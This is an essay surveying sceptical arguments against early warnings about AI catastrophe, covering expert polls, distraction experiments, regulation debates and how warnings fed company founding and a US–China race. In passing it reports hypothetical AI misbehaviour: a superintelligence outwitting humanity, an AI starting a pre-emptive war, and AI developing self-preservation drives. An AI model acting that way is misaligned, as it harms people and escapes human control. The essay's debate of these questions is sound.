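Brooks thought people in software badly underestimate how long it takes to change the physical world. Facebook could release new features almost hourly because copying code costs next to nothing. But many cars sold in 2017 would still be on the road in 2040, and the American air force expected to keep flying its B-52 bombers, last built in 1962, until at least then. Even new factories ran on a kind of controller that dates from 1968, and Tesla was advertising for technicians to work on them when Brooks wrote.

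He associated another of his seven errors with Hollywood. Film-makers change one thing about the world and leave everything else alone, so a family with a robot butler still reads a printed newspaper. He argued that pessimists make the same mistake when they imagine a superintelligence arriving in the world of 2017. Merely annoying machines would come first, he argued, followed by machines somewhat less intelligent and belligerent than the superintelligence. People would adapt both the machines and the world along the way.

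This is probably the best sceptical argument, because it gives a reason to think a late start would be good enough. But a dangerous AI system would itself be software, which Brooks himself says spreads almost instantly. The AI in Musk's story about the share portfolio needed only a trading account and somebody else's computers, not robots. Brooks also assumed that people would recognise the annoying machines as a warning and act on it in time.

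Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, said in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors* (Scharping, 2017) that the problem needed no immediate attention, because most of the 300 leading researchers he had surveyed thought human-level machines were at least 50 years away. He added that a healthy community of researchers was already working on safeguards and would have them ready by then. His second argument is somewhat at odds with his first, because those researchers were already giving the problem attention.

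### Rules for something nobody understands

In an interview with TechCrunch that July, Brooks asked what behaviour Musk wanted a regulation to change. A rule is pointless unless it applies to something that exists, and it should address a problem that somebody can describe. LeCun made a similar point in 2023, when he told the BBC that nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a jet engine safe.

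The sociologist Amitai Etzioni and his son Oren, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, argued in *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?* (2017) that governments should regulate applications of AI rather than AI in general. Like a Stanford study panel before them, they thought a general law would be misguided because AI has no clear definition and its risks differ from one use to another. They also argued that restricting all AI research to guard against a speculative danger would slow useful work, since programs were already helping to detect cancer and prevent aircraft collisions. The Etzionis supported a pause in developing autonomous weapons while countries negotiated limits, and a national commission on jobs if a review of the evidence showed a need for one.

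Oren Etzioni's three rules, published in the *New York Times* that September, follow the same approach. An AI system should obey all the laws that apply to its human operator, disclose that it is not human, and get permission before keeping or revealing confidential information. A legislature could have passed these rules in 2017 without taking a view on superintelligence.

The Etzionis also had a more ambitious proposal for "AI Guardians", programs that would check other programs, for example by keeping a driverless car within the speed limit. They wrote that people could not do this unaided because AI systems were becoming too opaque and could act too fast. They acknowledged that somebody would have to oversee the guardians too. Their proposal therefore depended on technology that didn't exist yet for overseeing systems that people can't follow, which is close to the research that those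 raising the alarm wanted to fund.

They were less convincing about machines' motives. They argued that smart machines have no goals of their own, and that it was hard to see why driverless cars would unite to march on Washington. But the danger Russell described comes from people giving machines badly specified goals.

Howard objected that if human extinction counts as an infinite loss, any chance of it outweighs every benefit, and since any invention might conceivably end in catastrophe, nobody could ever invent anything. He is right about infinite losses, but if the loss is finite, such as the deaths of everyone alive, the size of the probability matters again and the absurdity mostly disappears.

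LeCun's jet engine analogy suggests a partial answer to the argument about premature rules. Congress gave the federal government power to license pilots and inspect aircraft in 1926, thirteen years before the first jet flew. The officials knew nothing about jets, but when jets came, an organisation that knew how to inspect aircraft already existed. So early institutions can be useful even where early technical standards would be guesswork. But a purely American institution does not address the concern of Martin Ford, who writes about automation and told Scharping that the United States must not fall behind China.

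### Etzioni's poll

In March 2016 Oren Etzioni tried to find out what experts thought. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence sent a single anonymous question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, who are long-standing contributors to the field. It gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought "we" would achieve it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 people replied:

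| When superintelligence would arrive | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Within a decade | 0 |
| Between 10 and 25 years away | 6 (7.5%) |
| Further off than that | 54 (67.5%) |
| Not at all | 20 (25%) |

Only six people expected superintelligence by 2041. Etzioni called anything later "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

Dafoe and Russell replied that Etzioni hadn't asked the experts in his survey about a threat. Russell had taken part and answered that superintelligence was "more than 25 years" away, though he thought the risk was serious. They noted that a headline writer could just as well have reported that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable. They also argued that people shouldn't ignore a catastrophe because it is more than 25 years away, since by that logic governments could ignore climate change.

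They were right about the inference, because "more than 25 years" covers both 26 years and 500, which call for very different amounts of preparation. But their own counter-evidence was thin. They cited Bostrom's survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, in which more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity, but only 29 of the 100 had answered. In his response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and insisted that scientists should assess the risk from data. He didn't address the point about lead time, but *New article from Oren Etzioni* records that he later proposed warning signs to watch for, which he called canaries.

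Conitzer (2017), in *The AI Debate Must Stay Grounded in Reality*, was quite sceptical that human-level AI would come soon, but did not reach Etzioni's conclusion. He understood the fear that talk of superintelligence would discredit work on nearer problems. He still wanted people worried about superintelligence included in the debate, partly because some of the most surprising technical results had come from people with very high hopes for AI.

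### AI as a normal technology

By 2025 it was much harder to argue that AI could do only one thing at a time. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a sceptical case without relying on that premise. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI is and will remain a tool for the foreseeable future, and that people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so they don't mean the word as an insult.

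They argue that inventing AI methods, building products and adopting those products each happen at their own speed. A company may release a better model every few months, but a hospital that wants to use it has to buy a product, retrain staff, change its routines and satisfy regulators. So they expect the large economic and social effects to take decades, though they offer this as the median outcome and give no probabilities. Narayanan told the political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), that existential threats were a valid thing to worry about and that he was glad people were researching them.

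The journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), accepted the argument about jobs but not the reassurance about danger, pointing to cyberattacks, biological weapons and abilities that surprise even a model's developers. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in their answer, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), that an attacker doesn't have to wait for slow organisations to adopt AI. The slow deployment that Brooks's argument relies on therefore gives little protection against misuse.

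Their case against drastic rules is now that AI's spread is difficult to control. Nuclear non-proliferation works, to the extent that it does, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and they estimate that freely available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. Controls would have to become steadily harsher to keep up. They recall that the American government once restricted encryption software because criminals might use it, but had to back down. Encryption then made online banking possible. They would rather spend the effort on resilience, such as security testing for hospitals and power grids and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They admit that the American government is bad at this kind of work.

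But hospitals take years to secure, so building resilience is a form of early preparation. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with those raising the alarm more about which preparations to make than about whether to prepare. Their answer to Thompson deals with people misusing AI. It is weaker for a system that does harm without an attacker, where their argument depends entirely on the claim that people will stay in control.

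Hospitals' slow adoption of AI doesn't slow an AI company that uses its own models to build better ones. In response, Narayanan and Kapoor can point to an August 2026 essay in their list, *At a glance*, reporting that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues had agents work on unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the scientists who had originally studied the questions rejected both results. Two cases are limited evidence, though, and the engineering alone would have been astonishing a few years earlier.

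### LeCun and Marcus

Yann LeCun, who left Meta at the end of 2025 to start his own company, still thinks that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). One of his older arguments is that errors accumulate because a language model writes one small piece of text at a time. If each piece has a probability *e* of being wrong, and errors can't be corrected, an answer of *n* pieces is correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of 1 per cent, that is about 37 per cent for 100 pieces and about one in 23,000 for 1,000.

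The formula is correct, but it rests on false assumptions. Errors aren't independent, and models that write software now run their own code and fix what fails. LeCun is also pursuing human-level AI himself. His company is trying to build systems that learn how the physical world behaves, which he considers a better route to it. If he is right about language models and his alternative succeeds, the warnings will not have been premature.

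In September 2026, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, disputed that OpenAI's newest flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was AGI (Expansión, *AGI has arrived*, 2026). He may well be right. But every model before the first AGI will fail to be AGI, so this failure is little evidence of how far away AGI is. Marcus has never thought that his doubts were a reason for governments to wait. In 2023 he asked the US Senate for an agency to oversee AI because he feared what unreliable systems would do once companies deployed them widely.

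### Why experts disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) tried to find out why some experts worry about an AI catastrophe and others don't. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of such a catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and 9 per cent worked on AI safety. They rated nine statements, said how well they knew certain technical terms, read one of four short articles assigned at random, and then rated the statements again.

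Their answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool, thought catastrophic risks were overstated and expected to be able to switch off a misbehaving system. Others expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. Overall, 42 per cent agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, yet 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. At least 19 per cent must have agreed with both statements, which is roughly Conitzer's position.

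Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. Some 63 per cent of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the tendency of agents with quite different aims to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. People who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it. The articles, which should have reduced unfamiliarity a little, had no clear effect on anyone's views.

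The sample is another reason for caution. Nine in ten people emailed didn't respond, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject. Only 87 people reached the final third of the survey. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge that also funded Field's work.

### Zuckerberg in September 2026

Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. It called on companies to coordinate the speed of AI development. ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and that Musk posted "Dario is right".

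Three days after Amodei's essay, Zuckerberg implied that the industry had no need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. He had called the pessimists irresponsible in 2017, and by 2026 he was citing his company's caution as evidence that it could manage the risks itself. This fits Brooks's expectation that people would correct problems as they met them. But Meta's delay did not slow its competitors, and Musk had told the governors in 2017 that competition keeps a company from stopping alone.

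## The case that warnings distract from present harms

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, agreed with Brooks that AGI was a long way off. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2017), he argued that giving too much attention and money to an "AI apocalypse" could distract policymakers from harm that AI was already doing, and could discourage investment in research on its social effects. He called this opportunity cost the strongest argument against dwelling on killer machines.

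Critics argue that attention, money and legislative time are limited, and that talk of extinction takes them away from people whom AI has already hurt. Later critics added that this suits AI companies, because they would rather discuss a distant catastrophe than pay for present damage.

### Calo's neglected problems

Most of Calo's essay lists questions that already needed answers. A Wisconsin court had sentenced a man with the help of a commercial program that scored how likely he was to reoffend, and the state's highest court ruled that he could dispute the score but not the algorithm behind it. Companies could use AI to infer intimate facts about people from small details they had shared freely, such as where they ate lunch. If machines replaced workers, governments would also lose income tax.

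Calo wrote that government bodies also lacked expertise, since they were slow to hire technical staff and had to compete with industry for them. Officials without experts of their own either trusted what companies told them or failed to decide anything. He suggested new advisory bodies, a Federal Robotics Commission, or a revival of the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress until 1995. Any of these could have done what Musk wanted when he asked the governors for an agency to "gain insight", so the two men largely agreed on staffing.

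Calo was less convincing about the danger itself. He wrote that mainstream researchers thought machines capable of forming an intent to harm were hundreds of years away, a more confident claim than the surveys of the time justified. He also doubted that a machine could be primitive enough to pursue one arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, yet clever enough to outwit humanity. But a machine can be highly skilled at pursuing a goal it didn't choose, as chess programs that beat every human player show.

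He conceded that even a remote chance of catastrophe deserved some attention, but he thought it was getting too much. He feared what the information scientist Solon Barocas called an "AI Policy Winter", a term modelled on the periods when funding for AI research dried up. It is hard to find that excessive attention in the policy of 2017. The Obama White House had concluded a year earlier that superintelligence should have little impact on current policy, and nobody created the agency Musk wanted.

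### The argument after ChatGPT

By 2023, AI was getting far more attention. OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, the following March. The Future of Life Institute then published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training anything more powerful than GPT-4. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied three days later in a statement from DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded after leaving Google.

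They complained that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way: companies exploiting workers and taking other people's data to build products, synthetic media damaging public information, and power collecting in a few hands. They also argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" shifts responsibility from the builders to the machine. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and answer for their products' output, and wanted gig workers, artists and migrants facing automated border controls to have a say in the rules. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

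That May, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who had just left Google to speak freely about the danger, told CNN that Gebru's concerns were less existentially serious than machines taking over. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, said in *Fast Company* that she was stunned anyone would deny such harms were existential, when they fell hardest on minorities and insecure workers. They disagreed partly because Hinton used "existential" to mean the survival of the species, while Whittaker meant the lives and livelihoods of particular people. But even if they agreed on the word, her complaint about whose losses count would remain.

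Oxford professors Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) pointed out that experts had been warning about present risks for many years before Hinton spoke up. In June, the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It objected partly that the doomsday story let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of regulation. It ended by calling "fearmongering narratives" unconstructive. Price and Connelly (2023) quoted that passage in their reply, *Nature and the Machines*.

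*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) challenged the scientists and chief executives who had just signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important, as the pandemic and the war in Ukraine were. If the signatories thought that current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, it argued, the executives among them should shut down their data centres at once. This argument leaves out lead time and competition between companies, but it is fair to ask executives who believe in the danger why they keep building AI.

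Some evidence supports the claim about motives. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the US Senate to license the most powerful models. A month later, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to keep its general-purpose models out of the "high-risk" category of a law that was much closer to passing. But in 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a Californian bill specifically about catastrophic harm. They resisted binding rules of both kinds, which isn't what one would expect if they simply preferred to talk about catastrophe.

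### The House of Lords committee

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee heard 41 expert witnesses for *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) and concluded that concerns about existential risk "are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities". It thought the UK government had shifted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety. The committee judged it almost certain that existential risks would not appear within three years, and highly likely that they would not within ten, according to a passage quoted in International Business Times UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus*.

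The committee asked for faster work on disinformation, child abuse material and discrimination. But much of what it thought Britain was neglecting was commercial, and it wanted more computing power, more support for university spin-outs and a more positive vision of the opportunities. A government could follow this commercial advice closely without helping job applicants whom a hiring program had wrongly rejected.

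The committee thought existential fears were exaggerated, but it treated catastrophic risk separately. It defined a catastrophe as more than 1,000 British deaths and tens of billions in financial damage, which it thought unlikely within three years but could not rule out. It said the lack of agreed warning indicators needed immediate attention. It also recommended mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models, because it thought relying on voluntary commitments from a few firms would be naïve. People with existential fears were asking for such tests too.

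### Individuals and institutions

The distraction hypothesis makes two claims. The first is that people who hear about extinction worry less about present harms. The second is that talk of extinction changes what governments, companies and universities put on their agendas, fund, and hire experts to study.

Warnings about advanced AI could divert institutions' resources from present harms without making individuals worry less about those harms, and the reverse is also possible. A minister may worry as much as ever about biased software and still send the department's only machine-learning engineers to work on bioweapons risks. Calo's argument was almost entirely about institutions, but the best evidence is about individuals.

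### Three experiments on the public

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about individuals on 10,800 people. They recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The sample was 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice.

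Three groups of participants each saw five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to human existence, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would differ in subject but not in tone.

The main outcomes were three ratings. Capability was how likely AI was to cause a harm or be able to cause it, likelihood was the chance of the harm occurring within ten years, and impact was how significant the harm would be. The second experiment added the likelihood and impact ratings because the researchers realised that their capability question might have mixed the two. The third experiment repeated all three ratings.

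These are the effects of reading the existential headlines:

| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
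| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many, a few will look true by chance, so they adjusted their *p*-values upwards.

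As expected, the headlines raised fears of catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they had also distracted people from present harms, the ratings of immediate harm should have fallen. Six of the seven such ratings in the table rose, mostly by too little to rule out chance, and one fell.

The best evidence for distraction in the set is the one rating that fell. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after the adjustment. The third experiment did not reproduce the fall. The true change there, calculated from the published figures, was probably between −0.2 and +0.4 points, so a drop as large as the earlier one looks unlikely. However, half of the second experiment's sample was British and all of the third's was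 American, so the effect may differ between the two countries.

In the third experiment, participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of both kinds of harm about equally.

The experiments have limits. Five headlines are very little exposure compared with years of news coverage, and by 2024 even the control group had lived through a year of public talk about extinction. Participants also rated their concern about each danger on a separate scale, so they could give both nine out of ten, whereas a finance ministry has to divide a limited budget. And none of the three samples was made up of policymakers, the people Calo worried would be distracted.

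### The argument premise by premise

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, wrote out the broader argument so that they could check each step. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter, so he is hardly a neutral judge. They reconstruct the argument like this:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, lets AI companies frame public debate around future risks, and leads politicians to focus legislation on future AI.
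2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the harm that AI does today.

Therefore it distracts from addressing that harm.

For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it could have produced both the investment and the fear. More investment could also pay for work on present problems.

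Swoboda and his co-authors accept that executives are prominent in the debate about AI, but attribute this to the money and power that executives already had. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated debates about their industries, usually by playing down the risks. Swoboda and his co-authors grant that lobbying for self-regulation could distract from current harms, but deny that talk of extinction causes the distraction.

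Their evidence about how companies frame the debate is weak. They cite Google's chief executive, who in 2024 called his company's historically inaccurate AI pictures "unacceptable", and a complaint that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to keep employees from alerting regulators. But a company that apologises for an embarrassing product may still prefer to discuss distant risks with legislators.

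On politicians, they point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems in 2024 but vetoed the one on catastrophic harm. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job losses. These are good examples, but both are American, and the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee had found the British government's focus skewed.

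Their main objection to the second premise is that attention isn't always zero-sum. They cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who found that interest in AI ethics, judging by Google searches, had grown or held steady, and that organisations working on it were still receiving funds. This doesn't quite answer the critics. Suppose newspapers print 100 articles about AI's dangers one year, 80 of them on present harms, and 500 the next year, 300 of them on present harms. Coverage of present harms has nearly quadrupled, while its share has fallen from 80 to 60 per cent. Present harms have still lost coverage if some of the other 200 articles would otherwise have been about them.

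Some work addresses both present harms and existential risk, which is a better reason to doubt the trade-off. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that present harms can make a later catastrophe more likely. For example, disinformation weakens a society's ability to respond to an emergency, and a race between states encourages them to skimp on safety. They offer this as a hypothesis and don't measure the effects. Swoboda and colleagues concede that the overlap is incomplete, because removing bias from training data may not reduce existential risk.

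The reconstruction also makes the critics' argument harder to defend than necessary. Its first premise is true only if all four effects occur, but the critics need to show only one that distracts. It leaves out Calo's worry about research money and scarce expertise.

### What happened to budgets and laws

There is little evidence on whether warnings about catastrophic risk draw institutions away from present harms. A good test would track how much time, money and technical staff comparable governments gave to each problem before and after they took up catastrophic risk. No such study seems to exist, so the evidence is limited to individual cases.

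The strongest evidence for the critics comes from Britain. In September 2023, two months before it hosted a summit on AI safety, the government disbanded the advisory board of its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which had worked on biased algorithms. According to UK Parliament's *AI large language models have started a global discussion about the future* (2024), the new AI Safety Institute had £400 million to the end of the decade. In February 2024 the government announced £10 million to prepare its existing regulators for AI. The imbalance is striking, but it doesn't show that the regulators would have received more without the institute.

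The UK's AI Safety Institute grew out of fear of catastrophe. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias, which is a present harm. But the government also gave it a new team to study criminal misuse, including other present harms such as fraud and child abuse images.

Lawmakers seem to have added rules for advanced AI to rules on present harms, rather than replacing one with the other. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act dealt mainly with particular uses, such as hiring and policing. After ChatGPT, legislators added duties for the most capable general-purpose models, and the law they passed in 2024 contains both. In the United States, Kevin Frazier describes an imaginary congressional hearing in which a senator asks whether AI might "wake up" while voters worry about their jobs. Congress did address a present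 harm in 2025, when it passed the Take It Down Act against sexual images posted without consent, including AI-made ones.

The American states did not have an AI Policy Winter either. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and almost 150 of them became law. The bills covered deepfakes and biased decisions as well as rogue AI. The total doesn't show whether legislators would have done more about present harms without the talk of catastrophe, but it is hard to reconcile with the collapse of interest that Calo feared.

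The two causes can also suffer setbacks together. Biden's order combined safety tests for the most powerful models with measures against discrimination and fraud, and Donald Trump revoked the whole order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

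## The case that warnings hasten the danger they describe

Some critics of early alarm take the danger from advanced AI seriously but think the warnings have brought it closer. They argue that anyone who wants to persuade people that AI could end civilisation must first persuade them that it will be immensely powerful, and that some listeners act only on the claim about its power. An investor sees a chance to make a fortune, an engineer decides to build the technology before somebody less scrupulous does, and a defence minister worries that another country will have it first.

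### Advertising AGI

The best-documented example is Yudkowsky. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, recounts that Yudkowsky influenced Thiel's early AI investments, inspired one of DeepMind's co-founders and helped connect the company with Thiel, who became one of its first backers. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

On 3 February 2023 Sam Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky "has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded and been "critical in the decision to start openai" (Smoking Robot, 2023). Altman had a reason to spread the responsibility, since Yudkowsky had been accusing people like him of endangering everyone alive. But Yudkowsky largely agrees about the result, and has written that OpenAI's launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival".

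It is less clear that his warnings were what drew people in. Hagey notes that Yudkowsky at first wanted to speed up the "singularity", the point at which machines smarter than people take over technological progress, and became pessimistic later. Enthusiasts and alarmists both have to argue that AGI is possible, and in 2014 few respectable people would. According to Fortune (2025), Altman recalled that people were afraid to talk to him because he wanted to start an AGI project. When an idea is that unfashionable, a few persuasive believers can make a large difference. DeepMind and OpenAI already existed when Musk addressed the governors in 2017, so one more speech about the power of AI probably added little.

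### Founding a company out of fear

Someone who fears advanced AI can also become a competitor. He believes that nobody can stop it and that the leading developer is careless, so he decides to build it first. That takes a lot of money, so he looks for investors and then customers. His rivals speed up because they now have another competitor to beat.

Altman set out most of the early steps in an email to Musk on 25 May 2015, which later became a court exhibit. He wrote that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, with a non-profit to make sure the technology belonged to the world.

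Musk gave a similar account in court in 2026. He testified that Google's co-founder Larry Page had not taken the risks seriously and had called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. He said this was why OpenAI exists (Fortune, 2026). An idealistic founding story helped his case, because he was then suing Altman for more than $130 billion and alleging that Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, had betrayed the company's founding (Roytburg, 2026, *Musk vs. Altman*). The email is better evidence because Altman wrote it before they fell out, although he was pitching a project to a very rich man who already feared AI.

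Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million for OpenAI, but Musk told them to announce $1 billion, "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He later wrote that the work needed billions a year "immediately or forget it", according to emails that OpenAI published and Fortune (2024) quoted. OpenAI's 2018 charter warned of a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions. A year later the non-profit created a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft.

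Anthropic repeated the pattern. Researchers worried about safety left OpenAI and founded it in 2021, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). The company trained the first version of its model, Claude, in spring 2022 but held it back for safety research. It released a version only in March 2023, when it judged that the gap between Claude and public models had narrowed. By 2026 it planned to spend $518 billion on data centres and chips.

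In March 2023, Musk both signed the open letter asking for a pause and registered xAI. When he launched the company that July, he said he would have preferred a pause but did not think one was realistic. He argued that an AI built to be curious about the universe would want to keep humanity around because people are interesting. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI's lawyers argued that he was suing OpenAI so that xAI could catch up.

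A careful newcomer can still make the world safer. Let *a* be the chance of catastrophe if the existing developer builds AGI first, and *b* the lower chance if the newcomer does. Let *q* be the chance that the newcomer wins, and *d* the extra risk that competition adds whoever wins. The newcomer's arrival changes the total risk from *a* to

*qb* + (1 − *q*)*a* + *d*,

which is an improvement only if *d* is less than *q*(*a* − *b*). Suppose *a* is 10 per cent, *b* is 4 per cent and the newcomer has an even chance of winning. Then founding the company helps if competition adds less than three percentage points, and otherwise it does harm.

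Nobody has measured these numbers, but founders are likely to overestimate *a* − *b*, because people tend to think they are more careful than their rivals. If Anthropic's founders and Musk each believed they were starting the safest company, for example, at least one of them was wrong.

### From decisive power to a national race

In July 2017, China's State Council published a national AI plan that aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The slides *AGI* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2019) quote the plan's ambition to build a "first-mover advantage". On 1 September, Vladimir Putin said in a "science lesson" for the start of the Russian school year that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world" (Meyer, 2017, *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*). He also spoke against anyone gaining a monopoly and in favour of sharing the technology,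 but people rarely quote that part.

Musk replied on Twitter three days later that national competition for AI superiority was the "most likely cause of WW3 imo", Fortune (2017) reported. He added that an AI might start the war itself if it decided that a pre-emptive strike was the most likely way to win, according to The Moscow Times (2017). He meant this as a warning against racing, but it also spread Putin's claim to his millions of followers.

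Critics think a race starts when one government hears that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the rest for good. It concludes that it must not come second, so it spends more and regulates less. Its rival notices and does the same, which confirms the first government's fears. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the risks of talking about a race from those of an actual race. They feared that developers would cut corners on safety and that conflict would become more likely, and they looked for ways to describe AI that would encourage cooperation instead. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) reported that Putin's view, that the leader in AI would rule the world, had become commonplace in the world's capitals and that more than a dozen governments had announced national AI initiatives.

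Musk is hard to blame for China's plan, because the State Council had issued it by 8 July, a week before he spoke to the governors. AlphaGo's victories were probably a stronger influence. One could still link the warnings to the plan by arguing that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind find money, that DeepMind built AlphaGo and that AlphaGo impressed Beijing. But so many other people's decisions were involved that Yudkowsky's share of the responsibility is small.

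Better evidence comes from Washington. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that after ChatGPT, officials in Joe Biden's administration adopted the ideas that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. The administration had already restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, partly for such reasons. Some of the people involved came from the movement that had raised the alarm. Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford, worked on technology policy at the White House. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded two of the think tanks that helped shape the administration's thinking. (The article discloses that the foundation is also Transformer's main funder.) Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in 2024 for an alliance of democracies that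 would build AI quickly while denying chips to its rivals.

Warnings about AI's power did influence national strategy, but the race continued even under officials who doubted that AGI was near. Several of Donald Trump's officials rejected the idea that it was imminent, and one of them, Sriram Krishnan, called that idea "a distraction", yet Trump's 2025 action plan still declared a race for global dominance. People who dismiss the warnings also use the race to argue against regulation. Opponents of California's bill on catastrophic harm warned, on a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, that the bill would let China take the lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the same tactic in Congress, where Senator Ted Cruz argued that America would beat China by innovating, not by adopting European-style rules.

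Companies also had a financial reason to talk about China. Transformer cites a *New Yorker* report that in 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official eventually concluded that this was a sales pitch. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar point about Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre project that Trump endorsed. Stargate's backers justify the expense by citing the need to stay ahead.

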